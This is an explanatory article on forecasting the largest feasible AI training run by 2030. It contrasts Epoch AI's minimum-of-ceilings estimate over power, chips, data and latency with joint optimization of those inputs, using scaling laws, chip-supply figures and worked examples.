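# Estimating the largest feasible AI training run: minimum of ceilings or joint optimization

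## What limits a training run, and the two ways of adding up the limits

A training run is the single sustained computation that fits an AI model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, to data. Its size is the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers it takes, measured in FLOP. The runs behind leading language models have grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI updated in November 2026. Forecasters estimating how long this growth can continue usually look at four limits: electrical power, chips, training data, and latency, the unavoidable delay in passing results through a model and between chips. If each of these allows a different maximum, what is the largest run a developer could carry out?

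### Counting the computation

Two formulas give the size of a run. One starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilization × time

Utilization is the share of peak speed that the chips deliver in practice. They lose the rest mostly waiting for data from memory and from one another. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to how the institute fills gaps in its database of models, gives 30 to 50 percent as the typical range for large runs. Its worked example is ImageGPT, a 2020 image model whose training took 2,500 chip-days on hardware with a peak of 125 trillion operations per second. At an assumed utilization of 30 percent, that comes to 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

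The other formula starts from the model and its data:

C = 6ND

Here C is the compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens (a token is a short piece of text, about three quarters of a word). The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The forward pass, which runs the token through the model, takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. The backward pass, which computes how to adjust each parameter, takes about twice as many, or 4 FLOP. Text used twice in training counts twice in D. In a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for any given token, N includes only the active ones.

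The two formulas should agree, and a recent run allows a check. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model from the developer Reflection, with 501.3 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active. Pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, lasted 21.9 days on 6,144 Nvidia chips, each with a peak speed of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Average utilization was 18 percent, and only 77 percent of the elapsed time went into training steps that were kept in the finished model. The rest went to crashes, restarts and other uses of the cluster. Multiplying these figures gives about 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The second formula, with 23.8 trillion tokens, gives 3.3 × 10²⁴, which is close for a subject in which estimates routinely span a factor of ten. The same chips running at peak speed for the whole period would have done seven times as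 much computation, so a forecaster who knows only the number of chips still has a lot to guess.

Training runs now include more than pretraining. Reflection followed pretraining with four weeks of reinforcement learning on about 10,500 chips. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens what worked, so generating the attempts takes compute as well as learning from them. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) gives one way to count the compute per token: a forward pass to generate the token, another to run it through a reference model, and the usual 6 FLOP per parameter to learn from it. Each forward pass takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, so the total is about 10 FLOP per parameter per token.

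### Twenty tokens per parameter

C = 6ND leaves open how a developer should divide a given budget between a bigger model and more data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models to find out. They looked for the split with the lowest loss, a measure of the model's error in predicting text, and fitted this formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

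E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the data grows. With 6ND held at C, the best N grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best D as C^(α/(α+β)), so the best ratio of tokens to parameters grows as C^((α−β)/(α+β)). The exponents α and β are nearly equal. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that this makes the power on C almost zero, so the best ratio hardly changes with scale.

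That ratio is about 20. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their prediction with Chinchilla, a model of 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher, a model four times as large trained with the same compute, on nearly every task they tried.

Putting D = 20N into C = 6ND gives C = 120N², or equivalently C = 0.3D². A run with 100 times the compute therefore needs a model ten times larger and ten times as much data. The second formula is the usual way to estimate the largest run that a given stock of data can support.

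The rule is a starting point from 2022, and developers have since moved away from it. Small models are cheaper to run, so a developer who expects heavy use may train one for far longer than the rule implies. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, puts Meta's Llama 3 8B at roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter. The Swiss 70-billion-parameter model in *Apertus* (2025) was trained on about 210 tokens per parameter, and Beam on about 1,000 per active parameter.

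The data limit on a training run depends on the number of training tokens per parameter, r, as well as on the supply of text. A stock of D tokens supports a run of 6D²/r FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the indexed web contains 500 trillion tokens of text, excluding duplicates. With that stock, the largest run is 7.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP at r = 20 and fifty times smaller at r = 1,000. A forecast that uses a data limit therefore includes an assumption about how large a model the developer will build.

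### The four limits

**Power.** The power supply limits how many chips can run at once. The largest training run it allows equals the available power times the operations a chip performs per joule times the length of the run. Epoch AI estimates that an Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, needs 1,700 watts, including networking, cooling and other overheads. At that rate, the 16,000 H100s Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B needed 27 megawatts. Developers can pay for more supply, but adding it is slow. A gas plant can take under two years to build, and an American transmission line typically takes about ten.

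**Chips.** Factories can make only so many AI chips a year. In Epoch AI's analysis, the bottlenecks were advanced packaging, which joins a processor to its memory, and the high-bandwidth memory itself. Each developer also gets only part of the world's stock. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025, and that share had to cover research and serving customers as well as training. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been growing 2.5-fold a year, while that of training runs has been growing 5-fold. Runs can outgrow chip supply only temporarily, by using a larger share of the chips or lasting longer, because neither can increase indefinitely.

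The supply of useful **data** can limit a run because people produce new text more slowly than training runs have grown. Filtering out poor material reduces that supply, but developers can extend it by training on the same data more than once. Reflection, for example, trained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens by repeating some of its 13.7 trillion distinct tokens.

**Latency.** In each training step, a model processes a batch of tokens in parallel and updates its parameters before starting the next batch. Each step has a minimum duration, because results must pass through the model's layers in order and travel between chips, and adding chips does not remove that delay. Larger batches mean fewer steps, but beyond a critical size the extra tokens in a batch add little. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP at 20 tokens per parameter would use about 820 trillion tokens. In batches of 60 million tokens, the rumoured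 size for OpenAI's GPT-4, the run would take about 14 million sequential steps, which leaves 1.7 seconds per step if it lasts nine months.

The nine-month limit on training time is an economic judgement. A developer could train for two years, but better chips and methods would arrive in the meantime, and Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worth the lost opportunities. A developer who reaches that limit can still use more chips.

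### Bicycles and warm houses

Economists describe such trade-offs with a production function, a formula for the maximum output from given amounts of inputs. An isoquant is the set of all input combinations that yield the same output. On a graph with one input on each axis, it looks like a contour line on a map.

A workshop that assembles bicycles from frames and wheels can make only as many as the smaller of the number of frames and half the number of wheels. With ten frames and fourteen wheels, it can make seven bicycles. Two more wheels would allow an eighth, but another frame would not. The isoquant for seven bicycles is L-shaped, with its corner at seven frames and fourteen wheels, because frames and wheels can't replace each other. Economists call this fixed proportions, or a Leontief function, after Wassily Leontief.

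The owner of a house, by contrast, can keep it at a certain temperature through the winter with either more fuel or better insulation. In the simplest model, where all the heat leaks out through the insulated walls, doubling the insulation halves the fuel. A house that burns 2,000 litres of oil would need 1,000 after one doubling and 500 after two. The isoquant is a smooth curve, and each doubling saves less oil than the one before, with the first saving 1,000 litres and the second only 500.

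Some inputs to a training run are needed together, while others can substitute for each other. Chips and electricity are needed together in roughly fixed proportions, since an H100 without power computes nothing and neither does spare power without chips. Time can substitute for chips, because half the chips running for twice as long perform the same number of operations. The difficulty is deciding which relationship better describes the four limits taken together.

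Forecasters combine the limits on a training run in two ways. A minimum-of-ceilings estimate calculates the largest run that each input's supply would allow if nothing else were scarce, and takes the smallest of these ceilings. Joint optimization assumes the developer chooses all the inputs together, using more of one to reduce the need for another wherever the technology permits, and takes the largest run that any available combination can produce. Epoch AI's forecast that runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP will be feasible by 2030 is the best-known example of the first approach. A formula called the CES function covers the range between the two.

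### Feasible, chosen and capable

Both methods estimate the largest run that is technically feasible. In its forecast for 2030, Epoch AI leaves open whether a developer would choose to pay for such a run, noting that the cluster would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

Developers already choose training runs much smaller than the largest feasible one. The largest known AI data center, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. If all of it worked on one run for 100 days, at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second per chip and 40 percent utilization, the run would reach about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The largest known run that Epoch AI lists, for the model Grok 4, is a tenth of that, though developers keep many of these figures secret and larger runs may well exist. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) makes a similar comparison,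 counting the runs that would fit into a single month.

Developers use their chips for more than their largest training runs. Epoch AI found from media reports that most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or serving users. A record run proves that runs of its size are feasible, but the absence of a larger one is therefore weak evidence that a limit prevented it.

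A third question is how capable the resulting model would be. Gopher and Chinchilla used the same compute but performed quite differently. More recently, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. Its successor, GPT-5, outperformed it on many useful tasks, including coding, but probably took less training compute. If GPT-5 had followed the pattern of earlier GPT models, it would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP for pretraining, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*.

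According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), new post-training methods could match a model's performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute, though this figure rests on limited data. Applying those methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more experiments and more time than OpenAI could spare with competitors close behind, as well as training material that the company probably lacked. The smaller run was therefore partly a choice and partly the result of a shortage, and the two are not always easy to separate.

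The distinction between size and capability also affects what a data ceiling means. A developer with a fixed stock of text can always raise the FLOP count by training a larger model on it, since C = 6ND puts no cap on N. But in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, the term B/D^β depends only on the data, so the loss can never fall below E + B/D^β, however large the model becomes. Data therefore limits the size of a run only if the forecaster also requires the extra operations to improve the model meaningfully.

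## The case for taking the smallest ceiling

In August 2024 Epoch AI asked whether training runs could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. Six more years of such growth from Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest runs of that summer, would lead to a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. That is 10,000 times the estimated size of GPT-4's run, which was 10,000 times the size of GPT-2's in 2019. Epoch AI estimated how much of each of four inputs a single developer could obtain by 2030, and converted each amount into the largest run it would allow.

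| Limit | Supply for one run in 2030 | Largest run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 to 45 gigawatts, over several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 450 trillion to 23 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | a delay of at least 290 to 440 microseconds per layer | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² |

Epoch AI gave each range an 80 percent chance of containing the true value. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100.

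### From gigawatts and tokens to FLOP

American data centers had about 40 gigawatts of power capacity in 2024. At 15 percent growth a year, a mid-range forecast, they would reach about 90 gigawatts in 2030. Ordinary internet and cloud services would need about 60 gigawatts, leaving 30 for AI, ten times what it had at the end of 2023.

One developer could devote about 26 percent of this capacity, or 8 gigawatts, to a single run. Google had the most AI chips of any company at the start of 2024, about a third of the world's total. If a company splits its chips evenly between training and serving users in one year, and its training then grows fourfold, training will take four-fifths of the new total. Four-fifths of a third is about 26 percent. Actual runs take far less. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published a year later, puts individual leading runs at about 2.5 percent of installed capacity.

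An H100 needs 1,700 watts to perform 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers, a less precise format that doubles its speed. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030, which gives 4.7 × 10¹² FLOP per joule. A six-month run using 8 gigawatts at 40 percent utilization would then perform about 2.4 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The table gives a range because growth rates, the developer's share and the length of the run, which Epoch AI put at two to nine months, are uncertain.

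Epoch AI expected production of AI chips to grow by 30 to 100 percent a year, in line with the expansion of packaging and high-bandwidth memory. The silicon wafers that chips are cut from seemed plentiful. Two million H100s, the high end of the projections for 2024, would take only about 5 percent of the relevant wafer capacity at TSMC, the company that makes Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI added up production over the years, assumed that chips would get 44 percent faster annually, and applied the same kind of share as it had for power. Its median estimate was 100 million H100-equivalents and a run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. If TSMC devoted all its advanced factories to AI chips until 2030, the range would rise to between 10³⁰ and 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

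Epoch AI estimated the data ceiling by adding images and video to the 500 trillion tokens of text on the indexed web. The internet holds roughly 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. Epoch AI's central guess was that each image or second of video is worth 22 tokens of text, which adds about 400 trillion tokens, though the plausible value per image ranged from 2 to 290 tokens. Filtering out poor material shrinks the stock about fivefold, but training on the rest several times roughly offsets that.

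The upper end of the range depends on some generous assumptions. It starts with a stock of six quadrillion tokens, two quadrillion from text and four quadrillion from images and video. If that stock doubles by 2030, filtering removes 80 percent of it and the developer trains on the remainder ten times, the total comes to about 24 quadrillion. With 20 tokens per parameter, compute grows as the square of the data, so a roughly fiftyfold uncertainty about tokens becomes a 2,600-fold uncertainty about FLOP, which is wider than for any other ceiling.

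**Latency.** The shortest possible duration of a run is

T = t × L × D/B

where t is the minimum delay per layer for each batch, L the number of layers, D the number of training tokens and B the number of tokens in a batch. Inside a server of eight chips, one matrix multiplication and the exchange of its results take at least 13.7 microseconds. A layer requires eight of these for every batch, four in each direction, so t is at least 110 microseconds.

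Bigger models have more layers, and Epoch AI used a fit in which the layer count L grows as N^0.27. Since D = 20N, the minimum duration grows as N^1.27. With a delay t of 120 microseconds and batches of 60 million tokens, the largest model trainable in nine months has 700 trillion parameters and takes 6 × 10³¹ FLOP to train. A cluster big enough for that run would also have to pass results between servers, which raises the delay to about 400 microseconds and lowers the limit to 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP. But larger models may tolerate larger batches. Epoch AI assumed, speculatively, that batch size can grow roughly as the cube root of model size, and so reached the interval in the table.

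Power comes out as the tightest limit, followed by chips, and the headline estimate is that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP will likely be feasible by 2030. This is uncertain because three of the four intervals begin below that figure, so any one of those three constraints could keep runs smaller.

### Choices inside the calculation

Epoch AI's model is more than a minimum of four numbers, because it includes a choice between training at one site and training at several. In outline:

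power limit = max(one site, min(power at several sites, bandwidth between them))

largest run = min(power limit, chips, data, latency)

The inner minimum is there because sites that train a model together must exchange updates after every batch. With a single modern network switch at each site, each exchange would take about five seconds for a model with 16 trillion parameters, which would limit a 300-day run to 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, well below the headline estimate. But each link can use many switches, and switches are improving, so Epoch AI expected connections in 2030 to support between 3 × 10²⁹ and 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

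The estimate then uses whichever arrangement allows the larger run, a single campus or several. A single campus with 1 to 5 gigawatts would support 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, so using several campuses usually allows a larger run. A developer who cannot get enough power in one place can therefore lay fiber to another, so this minimum-of-ceilings estimate includes a small amount of joint optimization.

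Epoch AI's simulation draws values for uncertain quantities from probability distributions. It also links some of these quantities with a rank correlation, which determines whether high values of one tend to come with high values of the other. A rank correlation ranges from −1 (the rankings are exactly opposite) to 1 (the rankings are the same).

| Quantities | Correlation | Epoch AI's reason |
|---|---|---|
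| Growth of data center power; growth of chip production | 0.5 | Heavy investment in chips would bring investment in power |
| Growth of data center power; size of the largest campus | 0.5 | Bigger campuses suggest faster growth overall |
| Growth of data center power; bandwidth between sites | 0.3 | An effort to expand one would probably extend to the other |
| Length of run; growth of data center power | 0.5 | Developers short of power would train for longer |
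| Length of run; growth of chip production | 0.5 | Developers short of chips would train for longer |
| Length of run; growth of chip efficiency | −0.7 | Slow progress in chips could lead to longer runs |
| Stocks of text, images and video (each pair) | 0.7 | Plenty of one suggests plenty of the others |

Two rows of the table concern substitution, since a developer who trains for longer uses time in place of power or chips. Their signs look wrong. If scarce power leads to longer runs, slow growth in power should go with long runs, and the correlation should be negative. With a correlation of +0.5, the simulation would tend to combine scarce power with short runs and plentiful power with long ones. This would widen the range, while the stated reason calls for a narrower one. The table may misprint the sign. Even with the sign reversed, a correlation only makes longer runs more common when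 power is short, whereas a full optimization would choose the best length in each case.

### What Epoch AI set aside

Several possible adjustments appear only in the notes to Epoch AI's report. One is undertraining, which means training a model on less data than is recommended for its size under the 20-token rule. A developer who has run out of text can still improve a model this way, though less efficiently. Using Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, Epoch AI estimated that developers could undertrain by a factor of up to 3,000 before the benefit of further scaling fell to a tenth of its usual rate. That would raise the data ceiling considerably. Epoch AI tried the same adjustment for latency, found that it improved the model only slightly, and left it out.

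Sparse models, such as mixtures of experts, may instead lower the data ceiling. They perform fewer operations on each token, so they could use up the available text with much less compute, which Epoch AI estimates as at least ten times less at typical levels of sparsity. Sparsity also weakens the link between compute and latency, because the operations per parameter can fall while the number of layers stays the same. Researchers understood the scaling of sparse models poorly in 2024, so Epoch AI did all its calculations for dense models, which use all their parameters on every token.

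Developers may well face both complications at once. *Model size scaling in 2023 2031*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, projects that the largest runs will grow from 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026 to 2 × 10²⁸ in 2028, while the share of parameters that models use per token will fall from an eighth to a thirtieth. The extra sparsity should help as much as doubling compute. But the 2028 model would need 4.5 times as much data as it would have, and the post leaves open how much of the gain would remain.

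Epoch AI also excluded synthetic data, which is text that AI models produce to train other models, but it did estimate the compute required. In its estimate, a model with N parameters generates text for a new model trained with ten times as much compute, and therefore with √10 times as many parameters. The older model can produce text good enough for the new one by reasoning step by step, which takes ten times its normal compute. Generating a token then takes 10 × 2N = 20N FLOP, and training the new model on it takes 6 × √10 × N, or about 19N FLOP.

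Synthetic data would roughly double the compute needed. If it worked, a developer with enough power for 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP but no more human text could still do a training run of about 10²⁹ FLOP. In 2024 no one had shown that this works for pretraining at the largest scale, and a model trained mainly on other models' output may get worse. Epoch AI judged that synthetic data would probably help but left it out to be conservative.

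Epoch AI was similarly cautious about power, holding supply to the levels that utilities and analysts were forecasting, even though almost any developer able to afford the chips could also afford the electricity. Building new gas plants with carbon capture and fueling them would add about 20 percent to the cost of the chips, or 40 percent by 2030, as computing gets cheaper faster than it gets more energy-efficient. But money does little to speed up a grid connection, for which new American power plants were recently waiting five years on average.

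All of these adjustments except sparsity would raise a ceiling, so Epoch AI's figure is closer to a cautious estimate of what is feasible than to an outer limit.

### A minimum of growth rates

The online calculator for *Economics of the AI Supercycle*, a Stanford University seminar on the AI industry, uses a simpler minimum. It takes yearly growth rates for four inputs, by default 45 percent for chip production, 28 percent for memory bandwidth, 15 percent for energy and 35 percent for networks. It treats the lowest as the growth rate of total computing supply, citing Liebig's law, the agronomic principle that the scarcest nutrient determines the size of a crop. With energy at 15 percent and demand growing 310 percent a year, the calculator reports a gap of 295 percentage points.

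Stanford University calls the calculator a "pedagogical toy" and says it treats the inputs as independent, although more chips need more energy. Stanford also says the calculator allows only one bottleneck at a time and ignores differences between regions and between training and serving models.

One reason Epoch AI converted everything into FLOP is that the input growing most slowly need not be the scarcest. If there were enough electricity today for four times as many chips as exist, chip production growing at 45 percent a year would take six years to use up the surplus, and energy would not be a limit until then.

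The rates also measure different things. The 15 percent is growth in watts, but each watt supports more computation every year. If efficiency improves by 28 percent a year, the figure Epoch AI used, the computation that the energy supply can support grows by 47 percent a year. Energy would then be the fastest-growing of the four inputs instead of the slowest, and memory bandwidth would become the bottleneck.

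### Three and a half machines per gigawatt

In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a March 2026 podcast interview, the semiconductor analyst Dylan Patel argues that by 2028 or 2029 the limit on AI computing will be the number of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. These machines print the finest circuit patterns onto wafers, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes them.

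The calculation is a chain of fixed ratios. One gigawatt of Rubin, the chip generation Nvidia was about to announce, takes about 55,000 of the most advanced logic wafers, 6,000 of an older type and 170,000 memory wafers. The advanced logic wafers each go through an EUV machine about 20 times, which makes 1.1 million passes. The other wafers bring the total to about 2 million. A machine handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 percent of the time, so it makes about 590,000 passes a year. Dividing 2 million by 590,000 gives 3.4 machines, which Patel rounds to three and a half.

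Chipmakers already had 250 to 300 machines, and ASML was making about 70 a year. Patel expected ASML's output to rise to 80 in 2027 and a little over 100 a year by the end of the decade, which would give chipmakers about 700 machines in 2030. Those machines could produce 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year if they made nothing else, but some of their capacity will go to chips for phones and computers.

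The 200-gigawatt figure can serve as a check on Epoch AI's chip ceiling, which Epoch AI based on growth in packaging and memory. If one developer got 26 percent of a year's 200 gigawatts and used the chips for six months at the efficiency Epoch AI expected for 2030, the run would reach about 1.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Epoch AI's median was 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The two estimates share some assumptions, including the 26 percent, but they start from different parts of the supply chain and differ by less than a factor of two.

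The chipmaking machines needed for one gigawatt of data center capacity cost about $1.2 billion, while the data center itself costs about $50 billion. Chipmakers could therefore pay several times the current price for a machine and hardly change the cost of the data center. Yet supply responds slowly to higher prices. According to Patel, the machines' supply chain has more than 10,000 companies, each machine contains about 18 extremely precise mirrors, and the German optics firm Zeiss probably has fewer than a thousand people making them. Training more people to do this takes years.

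The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that commentators keep predicting some bottleneck will stop AI from growing, and companies keep finding a way round it, for instance by installing gas turbines when the grid is too slow. He asked whether chipmakers could go back to older factories, which don't need EUV. At equal numerical precision, Nvidia's A100 from that generation is only about three times slower than a recent chip.

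Dylan Patel replied that the real loss would be much larger. Large models run on hundreds of chips at once, and data moves at least ten times faster within a chip than between chips, so splitting the same work over more, weaker chips slows it down. Two recent Nvidia generations differed two- or threefold in raw speed but about twentyfold in performance when serving certain models. That comparison is for serving at high speed, and the penalty for training could differ. Patel also conceded that the industry might become desperate enough to use the old factories anyway.

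Earlier shortages were easier to work around, partly because chipmakers could shift capacity from phones and PCs to AI. Patel thinks they have little left to shift, now that Nvidia is the largest customer of both TSMC and SK Hynix, the leading maker of high-bandwidth memory.

ASML's plans have since grown. Gore-Langton (2026), in *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*, reported in October that the company had planned to raise capacity by 30 percent in 2027 and possibly by another 30 percent in 2028. If those percentages apply to EUV machines, production would reach about 118 a year in 2028, well above Patel's forecast. But even if production stayed at that level, the stock in 2030 would be only about an eighth larger than Patel expected, because so many of the machines would exist either way. Nordqvist (2026), in *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion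 quarter*, reported that even the larger plans fall short of customer demand for 2027 and 2028, and that the company is looking into a further expansion.

### Why the minimum is attractive

Taking the smallest ceiling makes most sense when nothing can replace the scarcest input before the forecast date. Construction times suggest that this is often the case. Patel says a chip factory takes two to three years to build and a data center less than one. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives one to three years for a very large data center, and four to five for Hyperion, a Meta site of more than 1.5 gigawatts. A project as slow as Hyperion, started at the end of 2026, would finish too late to contribute much to a run in 2030, whatever its owner was willing to pay.

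Taking the smallest ceiling also lets forecasters check each ceiling separately. Epoch AI assumes that chip production will grow 30 to 100 percent a year and that chips will get 44 percent faster each year, which implies that the computing power produced will grow between 1.9-fold and 2.9-fold a year. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), found growth of about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, inside that range. For power, Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record for the largest AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. A forecaster who concludes from this that the single-site limit is too low can raise it without changing the estimates for data or latency. If the supply of power turns out to be twice the forecast, forecasters will also know which number was wrong. A model that combined all the inputs in one formula would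 make such errors harder to trace.

A purely logical argument also shows that the largest feasible run cannot exceed the smallest ceiling, however easily the inputs replace one another. Each ceiling is the largest run possible when only one input is scarce, and scarcity in the other inputs can shrink that run or leave it unchanged, but cannot enlarge it. If the inputs must be combined in fixed proportions, the largest feasible run equals the smallest ceiling. A forecaster can therefore set this upper bound without knowing the elasticity of substitution (how readily one input can replace another), which nobody has established for power, chips, data and latency together.

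The argument works only if each ceiling holds whatever else the developer changes, and Epoch AI's ceilings don't. The data ceiling of 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² exists only because Epoch AI fixed the ratio at 20 tokens per parameter, but a developer can always train a larger model on the same text. The latency ceiling assumes a batch size and a nine-month deadline, and the power ceiling assumes that developers won't build more plants than the utilities forecast. The smallest of these ceilings can therefore be below the true limit. How far below depends on how far developers can depart from the assumptions and what they would have to give up to do so.

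## The case for optimizing all inputs together

Joint optimization lets the developer change any assumption that a minimum-of-ceilings estimate holds fixed, such as 20 tokens per parameter, if doing so makes a better run possible.

### The developer's problem

The developer chooses the number of parameters N, the number of training tokens D, the number of chips n, the duration T, and the sites at which to train. The aim is to make the run, 6ND, as large as possible while meeting all of these conditions:

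| Limit | Condition |
|---|---|
| Chips | n is no more than the developer can obtain |
| Power | n × power per chip is no more than the sites can supply |
| Computing time | 6ND is no more than n × speed per chip × utilization × T |
| Data | D is no more than the stock of usable tokens |
| Latency | T is at least t × L × D/B, the shortest possible duration |
| Deadline | T is no more than about nine months |
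| Money | Chips, power, data and links between sites cost no more than the budget |

Most choices about a training run affect more than one constraint. A longer run gets more computation out of the same chips and leaves more time for sequential steps, while extra chips need extra power and money. Epoch AI estimates that longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. If runs stop getting longer, developers could respond by using more chips or training across more clusters.

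Data limits the size of a run only if the extra computation has to be useful. The optimization problem therefore needs either a fixed ratio of training tokens (D) to parameters (N) or an objective of maximizing capability. To maximize capability, the developer minimizes the loss L(N, D) under the same constraints.

### Shadow prices

The shadow price of a limited input is the gain in output from one more unit of it. A developer with a million chips and power for only 800,000 gains nothing from another chip, so the shadow price of chips is zero, but power for one more chip would enlarge the run. With the same budget, the developer could have done a larger run by buying fewer chips and more power, up to the point where there was just enough power for every chip. Optimizing all inputs together therefore tends to make several limits bind at once, because a developer with a surplus of one input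 can enlarge the run by trading some of it for more of the scarce one.

The exception is an input that can't be increased by giving up some of another. If a grid connection takes five years at any price, power can remain the only binding constraint.

The rule of 20 tokens per parameter is itself the answer to an optimization problem, one in which compute is the only limit. At the best split, a model 1 percent bigger lowers the loss by as much as 1 percent more data:

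αA/N^α = βB/D^β

If both exponents are 0.35, the best ratio of tokens to parameters is (B/A)^(1/0.35). *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* notes that this ratio is 20 when B is about 2.85 times A. The calculation assumes that compute is the only limit on the number of tokens, so 20 is no longer the best ratio once text runs short.

### How the two methods are related

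Let x be a complete set of choices, and let c₁(x), c₂(x) and so on be the resulting ceilings. The largest possible run under those choices is the smallest ceiling, m(x) = min cᵢ(x). Joint optimization means finding the x that maximizes m(x).

If no choice affects any ceiling, m(x) is the same for every x, and joint optimization gives exactly the minimum of the ceilings. If choices do move the ceilings, let x₀ be the default choices in a minimum-of-ceilings estimate. The developer can still choose x₀, so the best result is at least m(x₀). Nor can the result exceed any ceiling at its most generous. Together:

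m(x₀) ≤ largest run ≤ minᵢ [ maxₓ cᵢ(x) ]

A forecaster can estimate a range for the largest feasible training run without modelling trade-offs by calculating the minimum of the ceilings twice, once with default assumptions and once with each ceiling set to the highest value any choice could give it.

The lower bound holds only if the developer can carry out x₀, which requires enough money and compute to reach that size on every input at once.

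### Buying data with compute

Suppose there is enough natural data for a run of 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP, the low end of Epoch AI's range, and the developer has enough computing for 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Limiting the run to the smallest ceiling would leave 70 percent of the computing unused.

The developer could spend some of the compute on making synthetic data. Epoch AI roughly estimated in 2024 that generating a synthetic token takes about as much compute as training on it. We assume that this is right and that synthetic tokens are as good as natural ones, which is uncertain.

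At 20 tokens per parameter, the data needed for a run of size C grows as √C. Natural data covers a share √(6 × 10²⁸/C) of it, and the developer has to generate the rest. Since generation costs as much per token as training, it takes C − √(6 × 10²⁸ × C) in total. Adding the C for training itself gives

2C − √(6 × 10²⁸ × C) = 2 × 10²⁹

Solving this quadratic equation in √C gives C ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The model would have 35 trillion parameters and be trained on 700 trillion tokens, about 250 trillion of them synthetic. The run is two and a half times as large as the smallest ceiling and about three-quarters as large as the next smallest.

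The calculation leaves out the compute needed to train the model that generates the data. In Epoch AI's estimate, training that model took a tenth of the new model's compute, which here would be 1.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The developer may well have such a model already by 2030. If not, training it from the same 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would reduce the final run to about 1.4 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

Both limits now bind, so more of either input would allow a larger run. Ten percent more compute would enlarge the run by 8 percent, and 10 percent more natural data would enlarge it by 4 percent. If we take the smallest ceiling instead, 10 percent more data would enlarge the run by 21 percent, and more compute would not enlarge it at all. The two methods therefore give different answers about which input the developer should try to get more of, as well as about the size of the run.

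### One budget, several ceilings

The developer in this example can't reach the compute ceiling of 2 × 10²⁹, because training at that scale would use all its compute and leave none for generating data. A forecaster who raised the data ceiling to allow for synthetic tokens, and then took the minimum, would get 2 × 10²⁹. That estimate is too high because the forecaster would have counted the same compute toward both ceilings.

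The same error can occur with money. Epoch AI estimated that the chips for a three-month run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would cost about $200 billion, and that powering them would add about 40 percent. A developer with $200 billion could buy either the chips for 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP or the power for 5 × 10²⁹, so taking the smaller figure gives 2 × 10²⁹. But chips and power together would cost $280 billion, so the budget covers only 1.4 × 10²⁹. The developer could make up the difference by training longer, since doubling the duration roughly halves the cost of the chips. For comparison, Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed about $50 billion to compute for all purposes in 2026, roughly triple its budget for 2025.

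Suppose k inputs share a budget, and the cost of each rises at least in proportion to the size of the run. Splitting the budget equally always pays for a run 1/k the size of the smallest ceiling, so sharing the budget can make the minimum of the ceilings at most k times too high. But inflexible assumptions can make the minimum too low by any factor.

A company must also divide its own chips among competing uses. In its ceilings for power and chips, Epoch AI assumed that a developer could devote four-fifths of its capacity to a single run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared what three companies spent on computing for research and development with the cost of training the models they released. These final runs accounted for 9.6 percent of the spending at OpenAI in 2024. The shares were 22.6 percent at MiniMax and 12.3 percent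 at Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models.

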